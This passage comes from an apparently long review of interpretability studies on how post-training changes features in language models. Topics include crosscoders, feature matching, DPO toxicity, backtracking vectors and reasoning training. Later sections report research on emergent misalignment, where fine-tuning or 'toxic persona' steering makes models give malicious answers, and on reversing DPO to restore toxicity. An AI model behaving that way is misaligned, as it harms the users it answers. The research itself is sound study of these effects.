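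Chopra also argues that safety training differs from the other tasks because it disrupts more features in the early layer (30) than in the late one (10). This is weaker evidence than it looks because the counts follow from the number of directions of change that stood out in each layer. Chopra collected the ten most frequently switched features for each of these directions, and there were three in the early layer and one in the late layer.

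### One dictionary for two models

A dictionary trained on the base model can describe a chat model using only the directions the dictionary already has. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from both models at once, so it can also find directions that only one of them uses. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works and why its first results were misleading. Researchers can also extend the method to three models, for instance to compare two kinds of post-training.

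Both models read the same text x, and the crosscoder takes their internal states at the same layer, h_base and h_chat. From these it computes one activity value f_j(x) for each dictionary entry j. The two models share this value, but each has its own direction for the entry, d_j. The crosscoder then reconstructs each state separately:

ĥ_base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

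Training reduces both reconstruction errors and keeps most activity values at zero. An entry that is no use for describing the base model should end up with a base direction of length close to zero. The relative norm measures this:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when an entry has the same length in both models. If its length is 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, Δ is ½ (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975. Minder and colleagues call an entry shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if above 0.9, and base-only if below 0.1.

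The original method keeps activity sparse by adding a penalty to the training loss, the sum over all entries of

f_j(x) (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

This penalty can make a shared entry look chat-only in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose an entry really contributes an amount a to a state, and the crosscoder stores an amount s. Leaving everything else aside, it minimises

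(a − s)² + λs

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best value is s = a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. Let λ be 1, and let the real contributions be 1.2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder stores 0.7 for the chat model and nothing for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, which means chat-only, although the entry is a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. With the real contributions it would have been 0.83.

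The other error is latent decoupling (a "latent" is a dictionary entry). A crosscoder can describe a concept that both models have with one shared entry, or with one chat-only entry and one base-only entry that are active on the same texts. If each direction has length 1 and each entry has activation f, the penalty is f × (1 + 1) for the shared entry and f × 1 + f × 1 for the two separate entries. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only entries with identical directions.

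To find falsely labelled entries, they ask how well an entry's chat direction helps to describe the base model's actual states. They choose the number β_base that minimises

Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j,chat − h_base(x)‖²

and then do the same for the chat model. The ratio β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for an entry that is specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, it is (0.4/0.7) / (1.2/0.7) = 1/3, which recovers the real proportion. They repeat the calculation on two parts of the states. If the entry helps to describe what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model, this indicates shrinkage. If it helps to describe what the crosscoder did reconstruct, other entries are already doing its job, which indicates decoupling.

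Minder and colleagues applied this test to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 entries that the original method labelled chat-only failed. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not penalize length, so it does not push weak base directions to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept, because two entries would take up two of the limited places. Most of the entries that this crosscoder labelled chat-only passed the test.

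### What was specific to the chat model

The entries that remained specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B mostly concern conversation. Several relate to refusals and have different triggers, such as requests for harmful instructions or statements that stereotype a group. Others respond when the user says something false, asks for a summary or specifies the length of the answer. One responds to questions about experiences and emotions, especially the model's own. Its activity was 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?".

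These entries also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of entries to the base model's internal state, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 entries with the highest relative norm. Adding the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, while adding the bottom half closed 6 per cent.

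Adding every entry in the dictionary closed 78 per cent of the gap over those nine tokens and 59 per cent over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. A list of chat-specific entries therefore doesn't fully describe what post-training changed, especially after the opening of an answer.

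About 40 per cent of the chat-only entries were active mainly on the chat template's markers. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's states only at those markers and the base model's states everywhere else, the outputs came about as close to the chat model's as they had with the top half of the entries. So much of what is specific to the chat model at this layer occurs at tokens that are rare in ordinary text, which helps explain how most features could survive while the model's behaviour changes so much.

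Even a correctly labelled chat-only entry may not be a new feature. A crosscoder gives each entry one activity value for both models, so it needs a separate entry to represent an old direction that has started to respond to different inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such cases from new features. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Galichin and colleagues, who examined a nearby layer of the same model. Some of the refusal entries that look specific to the chat model may be old directions that now respond to different inputs.

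Crosscoders are also less reliable when the fine-tuning is narrow. Existing versions struggle to find small, local changes, so *Delta-Crosscoder* changes the training loss to favour directions that differ between the models. But narrow fine-tuning can leave a clear trace in the average difference between the models' activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference pointed to words like "Cake" and "Culinary".

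A shorter write-up of the same work covers 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 97 per cent of them. In one model, mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of pretraining text removed the trace. Ordinary post-training uses much more varied data, so it may disturb a model's features less than experiments on narrow fine-tuning suggest. The same doubt applies to Chopra's models, which were each trained on a single task.

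### When do two features count as the same?

Researchers who compare dictionaries often count two entries as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is loose because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49).

Even with this rule, many entries have no match when the model is unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. They paired entries to maximise average similarity, and counted a pair as a match only if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions that detect an entry and those that reconstruct it. Only 42 per cent of entries matched in Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30 per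 cent in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Many unmatched entries still had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation does not show that an entry would reappear in another dictionary.

Two dictionaries trained on the same base model might differ as much as one trained on the base model and another trained on its chat version. If 70 per cent of the entries in a base-chat comparison have no match, that doesn't show that post-training replaced 70 per cent of the features. Starting from the same random seed can cause the opposite error by making separately trained dictionaries look more alike than they otherwise would, and Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started this way. A frozen base dictionary or a crosscoder avoids the matching problem, but another random seed could still produce a different list of drifting or chat-only entries.

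The instability is less damaging if the unstable entries contribute little to the model's predictions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, an entry from one dictionary had a match in another about 75 per cent of the time. This rate is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Most entries reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable entries damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

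Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries of different dictionaries lie in similar subspaces, meaning that they are different combinations of roughly the same underlying directions. For example, one dictionary might contain the three directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another might contain

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no pair passes the 0.7 test. A feature that seems to disappear may therefore only have been described differently. Some of the instability also comes from how researchers train dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a modified method makes independently trained dictionaries agree more.

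Similar directions also don't guarantee the same feature, because different circuits (groups of connected components that do a particular job) can use similar directions for different properties. For example, if one dimension of activation space stands for sharpness and another for violence, one circuit might read the direction (1, 0) to detect sharp objects, while another reads (0.8, 0.6) to detect weapons. The cosine similarity of these directions is 0.8, so the usual rule would treat them as one feature. But suppose both circuits have a threshold of 0.9. A kitchen knife, with the state (1, 0), produces 1 in the sharpness circuit and 0.8 in the weapons circuit, so only the sharpness circuit responds. A sword fight, with the state (0.8, 0.6), produces 0.8 and 1, so only the weapons circuit responds. If post-training replaced one circuit with the other, someone comparing directions would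 wrongly conclude that the feature had survived.

Looking at the texts that activate an entry does not fully solve this problem either. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, describes a model naming the colour of grass. Several dictionary entries respond to the word "green". Two of them are active in similar texts and directly promote similar output words, but have different causal effects on the model's behaviour.

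A feature is defined partly by what triggers it, so a feature that survives post-training should keep its triggers as well as its direction. The truth direction does well by this standard. On statements about cities, a probe fit to the base Llama model classified the post-trained model's states with 95.9 per cent accuracy, slightly better than a probe fit to the post-trained model itself. The refusal entries that Galichin and colleagues studied kept their directions but gained a new trigger, becoming active on harmful requests. Survival therefore has to be judged separately for each feature, and the fit of a base dictionary to the chat model is not enough to establish it.

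## Are surviving features put to new uses?

A feature can keep its direction and its triggers and still affect behaviour differently after post-training. To measure its effect, researchers intervene: they add the feature to a model's internal state, remove it, or replace it with its value from another run, and then look at the output. In a simple linear case,

effect on behaviour = a × s

where a is how active the feature is and s is how strongly the rest of the network responds to it. Recordings of internal states measure a, and interventions measure s. If the same intervention has a different effect after post-training, s has changed, and this is rerouting. If s is the same but a is different on the same text, the feature has new triggers, and this is revision.

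### Old capabilities under a thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used small networks so they could control exactly what the networks learned. In the main experiment, they pretrained a network to count letters in strings, nearly always a's and very rarely b's. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's. Every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

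The network learned this shortcut. It did well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it. Jain and colleagues call the extra step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an old capability. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons afterward restored the network's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A linear probe could also still read the number of a's from the network's internal states.

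When trained to count a's again, networks that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, while networks that had practised counting b's more during pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000. Networks that had learned to count b's from the start took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so the removal of neurons is better evidence that the shortcut networks still had the old capability.

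Jain and colleagues found a similar result in models that write simple children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and the researchers then fine-tuned them not to. After one fine-tuning method, 12 per cent of a model's stories had a twist, but 30 steps of training on stories with twists raised this to 56 per cent. A model that had never been trained on twists also started at 12 per cent but reached only 31 per cent in the same number of steps.

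In the counting experiment, training linked the feature for the number of a's to answers about b's. This is rerouting, and it comes close to repurposing in the full sense because Jain and colleagues wrote the training data and so know what it rewarded. Counting the a's and adding one always gave the right answer, so training favoured the new use. But the old feature did not always stay intact. At the higher learning rate, the probe read the number of a's less accurately from networks that had learned the shortcut.

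### A better version of the same circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. They gave it prompts that placed objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". They found 72 attention heads that matched the model's full accuracy of 66 per cent when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. Some of these heads detect the position of the right object in the prompt, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and the rest use it to fetch the object.

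Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy on the box task to 82 per cent. In the fine-tuned models, the 72 heads of the original circuit alone scored 72 to 73 per cent, while random sets of heads scored about 1 per cent. The original circuit therefore still performed the same function, and did so more accurately. The remaining gain required other heads. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which contained most of the original circuit.

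Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from the fine-tuned models into the base model. This raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, so its later layers could use the improved signal without further training. The experiment shows where the improvement appears, but these heads' outputs depend on the fine-tuned model's earlier layers, so the weights that cause the improvement could be in those layers.

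Of the four possible results, this is mainly the strengthening of an existing link, because information about position guides the same step as before, but more reliably. The additional heads may also carry new features. Arithmetic training may have rewarded tracking positions in general, but it cannot have rewarded finding objects in boxes, so the improvement on this task is a side effect. The study covers one task and one model family, though the hint-following heads that Gupta and colleagues found in base models are a similar case of post-training building on old components.

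### Bypassing toxic features

Post-training can also weaken a link. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. Each neuron in the network's feedforward layers adds

σ(x · k) v

to the internal state x. The key k determines when the neuron is active, the value v is the direction that it adds, and the function σ turns negative numbers into numbers close to zero. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose values make insults and swear words more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed the keys and values of these neurons. Instead, tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less.

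To undo DPO's effect, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458. This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but it is weaker evidence about how DPO works. Suppose a neuron's key is (1, 0), and DPO moves the internal state from (2, 1) to (0.3, 1). Ignoring the details of σ, the neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0.3. Multiplying the key by ten raises the activation to 3, higher than before DPO. Boosting a toxic neuron this much might make the model toxic even if DPO worked some other way.

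*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports a more direct test. In several pretrained models, the researchers set the toxic neurons' activity to its post-DPO level and left the other neurons alone. This produced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so most of the reduction comes from changes other than bypassing these neurons.

Whether the bypass counts as rerouting depends on which part of the network we call the feature, but either way the toxic neurons gain no new use. If the feature is an earlier signal that the text is hostile, and the toxic neurons are its readout, then DPO weakened the link between them, which would be rerouting. If the toxic neurons are themselves the feature, DPO changed the feature, because they now respond to fewer texts.

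DPO's changes were also much more spread out than the wrappers in the counting networks. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. This is a conjecture, since the penalty acts on the weights only indirectly.

### A base-model direction that triggers backtracking

Creating a new link is a bigger change than strengthening or weakening an old one. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a possible example. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a base model that indicate whether the model knows about the person or thing in a question. Changing the activity along these directions in the chat model could cause it to refuse to answer or to invent an answer. Chat models learn much of this kind of refusal in post-training, so the directions probably became linked to refusal then.

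*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) looks for a new link by making the same intervention in a base model and a reasoning model. It studies backtracking, in which a model abandons its current approach to a problem and tries another, often starting with the word "Wait". Earlier, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) found that models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 backtrack more than ordinary instruction-tuned models. It also computed steering vectors for backtracking, and found that adding one to a distilled model's internal states made the model backtrack more, while subtracting it made the model backtrack less.

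Ward and colleagues asked whether the base model already had such a direction. Their reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They had it solve 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Then both the base model and the distilled model read these solutions. For each model, Ward and colleagues computed

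v = (mean state shortly before backtracking) − (mean state overall)

The method worked best at layer 10 of 32, using states from 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking began. These tokens usually fall at the start of the previous sentence, before the model has written "Wait", so the vector does not simply encode that word.

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's states, the distilled model backtracked about as much as it did with its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

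The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Unrelated directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the match is far above chance. But at 0.74, one direction accounts for only about 55 per cent of the other's squared length. Both models had also read the same solutions, which would make the vectors more similar. The models seem to share a direction, but training may have changed it somewhat.

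Almost any disturbance might cause a reasoning model to reconsider, so Ward and colleagues also tested five other changes to the distilled model's states. They added the average state, random noise, a steering vector for making deductions, or one for setting up the problem, or they scaled up the existing state. The backtracking vector produced many more uses of "Wait" than any of these. Random noise also had a noticeable effect, and the text seemed to remain coherent. Ward and colleagues leave open why noise has this effect. One possible explanation is that training linked backtracking to signs of trouble in general, and that noise produces some of these signs.

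The vector might also do nothing more than make the word "wait" more likely. To check this, they multiplied it by the output weights w_t of every token t that contains "wait" or "but", and averaged the results:

score = mean of v · w_t

The base model's layer-10 vector had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers had significant positive scores but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 vector therefore cannot work by directly promoting the output word. It must act through the layers after layer 10, which is where a new readout would be.

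The main measure of backtracking was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which is only a rough guide. GPT-4o classified about 63 per cent of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking when the model was not steered, and about 48 per cent under the strongest steering. When Ward and colleagues judged such sentences themselves, they classified about 83 per cent as backtracking.

Their study covers one reasoning model, and the direction explains only part of its backtracking. The direction is active in many places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Steering also works only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that several features together trigger backtracking.

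The experiment is good evidence of rerouting, because a direction that both models share causes backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model. It is less clear that the link between the direction and backtracking is new. Base models follow hints in plain text but rarely in chat format, and the base model here might likewise have a link that works only in certain kinds of text. Other researchers have recovered some of the gains of reasoning training by steering base models, which makes this more plausible. This could be tested by steering the base model while it continues one of the distilled model's solutions, where "Wait" is a likely next word.

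Ward and colleagues describe their result as repurposing. But adding a vector by hand bypasses whatever normally activates the feature, so the experiment does not show that the same things still activate it. Nor does it show whether training favoured the new effect.

### Tasks that need only a new readout

In very small networks, researchers can work out in advance whether a new readout would be enough. The addition networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* learned tasks such as (a + b + 7) mod 31 much faster than networks trained from scratch. To solve this task, an addition network can keep all its hidden features and move its output weights:

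w′_(c+7) = w_c

Here w_c contains the weights that score answer c, and c + 7 wraps around at 31. The weights that used to score answer 12 now score 19. Another task shuffled the 31 answers in a fixed way, and moving the output weights solves it too.

Multiplication needs different features, and networks pretrained on addition took longer to learn it (1,800 to 2,020 epochs) than networks trained from scratch (1,200). With subtraction, prior training helped only the networks with a concentrated addition circuit, which hardly used many of their neurons. When the researchers removed these spare neurons before fine-tuning, the time needed to learn subtraction rose from 652 to 1,204 epochs. Many of the features these networks used for subtraction therefore seem to be new ones built in the spare neurons.

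The comparison suggests that training finds a new readout quickly when the old features are enough. Training could change every weight, so confirming this would require freezing the hidden layers and training only the output weights.

### Persona features: an old effect with new triggers

Sometimes a feature starts to control a model's behaviour without gaining a new kind of effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

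Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal states for pretraining text and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each of them. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in pretraining text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Several other features with strong effects concern sarcasm.

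The toxic persona feature's activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any other model tested. Subtracting the feature made the misaligned models much better behaved. Adding it to the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, made that model misaligned.

The link from this feature to malicious answers therefore existed before the narrow fine-tuning. In the formula a × s, fine-tuning raised a, and s was already high. For backtracking, the two models differed in s instead. The toxic persona feature is now much more active on ordinary questions than it was before, so this change is closer to revision than to rerouting. The original GPT-4o had already been through post-training, so the experiment does not show whether the link came from pretraining.

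Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all its misalignment. This resembles the quick revivals that Jain and colleagues found in much smaller models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, confirmed the main result in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They chose about 30 features per model whose activity had changed strongly and whose descriptions suggested a connection to misalignment. A fifth of these features made well-behaved models misaligned when used for steering. The strongest produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Random features from the same strongly changed pool had almost no effect in the three models where Vetter and colleagues tested them.

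They also found that how much a feature's activity changed did not predict how well the feature worked for steering. A list of the features that changed most during post-training is therefore a poor guide to which features affect behaviour.

Research on models that process images also describes revised features as "repurposed". Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, examined a model built from Llama-3.1-8B by training it on images and text together. They further trained a dictionary of the original language model's features on the new model's internal states. About 5 per cent of the features responded to images and had turned away from their old directions. Some of these respond to questions about where objects are. Features with new directions and new triggers have been revised, whatever their effect on behaviour. The 5 per cent figure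 depends on the cutoff, because the researchers counted a feature as turned if it was among the quarter that had turned most.

### Did training favour the new effect?

Steering a finished model can show that a feature has a causal role, and repeating the experiment on the base model can show that the role is new, but neither can show that training kept the feature because of that role. For example, steering would give the same result whether the link from the layer-10 direction to backtracking formed because it helped the model predict where "Wait" appears in its training examples or as a side effect of learning to write longer solutions.

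An intervention during training comes closer to settling the matter. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The differences between its internal states gave a small set of directions related to the speaker's character. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model to give harmful advice while removing these directions from its internal states:

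x′ = x − P Pᵀ x

where the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the set. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the persona directions removed throughout training, none were. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf removed the persona directions only after training, the misalignment fell by just 36 per cent, so they mattered more for the formation of the behaviour than for its later expression.

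This is evidence about the training process, which experiments on a finished model alone cannot provide. But without the persona directions, the model also failed to learn the harmful advice in its training examples. It may need these directions to give bad advice of any kind, in which case removing them simply prevented it from learning the task. The starting model had also already been post-trained, so the directions may not come from pretraining.

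The result may also depend on the method. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from a persona direction during training instead of removing it. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent, perhaps because training compensated for the steering.

Even a clean result would not show which of the feature's effects training had favoured. Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious persona makes the bad answers in the training examples more likely, so training amplifies it. If this is right, training favoured the feature's effect on answers about the topic of those examples, and the malicious answers to unrelated questions are a side effect, as hint-following was for the models that Gupta and colleagues trained on ordinary assistant examples. In that case, experiments that measure only answers to unrelated questions measure an effect that training did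 not reward.

A feature can also persist for reasons unrelated to its new use. The backtracking direction is active in much of the distilled model's text, so other parts of the network may use it for something else, and training might have preserved it for that reason alone. Researchers could test this by blocking the feature's role in backtracking during further training, leaving its other connections intact, and checking whether it decays.

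## Do reinforcement learning and imitation of a teacher change features in different ways?

The studies of old features in new roles used many kinds of post-training, so they don't show whether the kind matters. There is some reason to expect it does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so training mostly strengthens behaviour it already shows at least occasionally. In distillation, the model learns from a teacher's solutions, which may contain steps it would almost never take by itself. Reinforcement learning might therefore mainly reroute existing features, while distillation might create new ones.

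### Steering a base model at the right moments

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to turn base models into reasoning models without changing their weights. They separate reasoning mechanisms, such as checking a result or splitting up a problem, from the heuristic for when to use each one. If the base model already has the mechanisms, steering it at the right moments should be enough.

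The researchers first made a list of behaviours. A reasoning model wrote solutions to about 12,000 exam questions, and they averaged its internal states over each sentence. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these averages. The final versions had only 5 to 15 dictionary entries, with at most three active per sentence, so each entry had to cover a common kind of sentence. Another language model labelled the entries, using names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations". When the researchers retrained one of these autoencoders with different random seeds, about 93 per cent of the entries matched, a far higher share than Paulo and Belrose found for large autoencoders.

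Next they trained a steering vector for each behaviour in the base model. The base model read the reasoning model's solutions, and the researchers picked out the tokens that were not the base model's first choice. At each of these tokens, the autoencoder gave the behaviour c, and the base model's state h became

h′ = h + α(h, c) v_c

Here v_c is the vector for behaviour c, and a small extra network computes the strength α from the base model's state. Training adjusted the vectors and the extra network to make the reasoning model's token more likely.

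The finished hybrid runs both models at once. When they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's state and picks a behaviour, and the hybrid adds that behaviour's vector to the base model's state. The measure of success is

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1 per cent of MATH-500, a reasoning model trained from it by reinforcement learning solved 95.8 per cent, and the hybrid solved 81.8 per cent. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 percentage points that the reasoning model gained over the base model, or about 60 per cent. The table gives each pair's average recovery over GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 mathematics problems.

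| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −2% |
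| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20% |

The four pairs trained by reinforcement learning average about 76 per cent, and the four distilled pairs average about 8 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for distillation, but the average reaches 11 only if QwQ-32B is included.

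The best comparison is between the three 32-billion-parameter pairs, because they share a base model. On MATH-500, steering added 20.7 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 5.4 points for each of the other two. QwQ-32B also went through reinforcement learning, but its result matches the distilled model's, so later reinforcement learning did not undo whatever imitation had changed. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is weaker because the distilled model started from a base model specialised in mathematics. That base model solved 66.5 per cent of MATH-500 without steering, while the hybrid in the other pair reached only 55.2 per cent.

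The steering vectors, the choice of behaviour and the timing of the steering all contribute. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gain on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing behaviours at random reduced this to 20–28 per cent, and using random vectors made the hybrid perform worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28 per cent of the gain for the larger model and none for the smaller one.

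Some of the recovered gain may simply come from working step by step. The base models received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap, as very short programs did for Olmo 3. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid mostly steered toward ordinary steps such as calculating, listing the given data and stating the answer. In two of the distilled pairs, it often steered toward comments on the model's own reasoning, which are much rarer in textbook solutions.

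### What the hybrid takes from the reasoning model

The hybrid still uses the reasoning model at every token. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can carry out the steps when something else chooses them, but not that it could choose them itself. High recovery is evidence that the behaviours were already in the base model, but the reasoning model might choose well among them because it has new features, such as one that detects likely errors.

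The reasoning model is unlikely to be passing on answers through the choice of steering vectors, because it is hard to see how vectors for general behaviours would encode a number. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it cannot be doing so, because the hybrid steers only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in the pairs trained by reinforcement learning and has few vectors to choose from. Those limits alone don't rule it out. In a 500-token solution with 30 steered tokens, 30 choices among 15 behaviours could carry up to 30 × log₂ 15 ≈ 117 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10.

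In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler hybrid that substitutes tokens instead of steering. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult competition for school students, from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The hybrid used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. It scored 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain.

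Timing matters in this experiment too. A fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas lowered accuracy to 4.5 per cent, even though the trained model often uses that word. However, in the 38 successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words. Only 2.6 per cent were openings, pauses such as "Wait", or the start of a word such as "Re-examine". Knowing when to pause and check may therefore be a small part of what reinforcement learning teaches.

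Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* that reasoning models correct themselves in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Among answers to the same mathematics question, those with a self-correction were right more often than those without one, by 27 percentage points in a reasoning model but only 8 in its ordinary counterpart. Reasoning models may choose better moments to correct themselves, or make better corrections. The study does not separate reinforcement learning from distillation.

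### One base model trained both ways

The models in Venhoff and colleagues' pairs came from different developers, who used different problems and training recipes. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models with each method, imitation and reinforcement learning, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, Qwen3-32B wrote full solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. Reinforcement learning used only the final answers.

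Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 26.0 to 68.4 per cent with imitation and to 77.0 with reinforcement learning. The two methods differed more outside mathematics. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 78.5 to 51.8 per cent with imitation and rose to 89.5 with reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B, imitation lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76.1.

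Shi and colleagues then trained crosscoders on the models' middle layers, both for each trained model with its base and for all three models together. For each entry in a two-model crosscoder, they computed

‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

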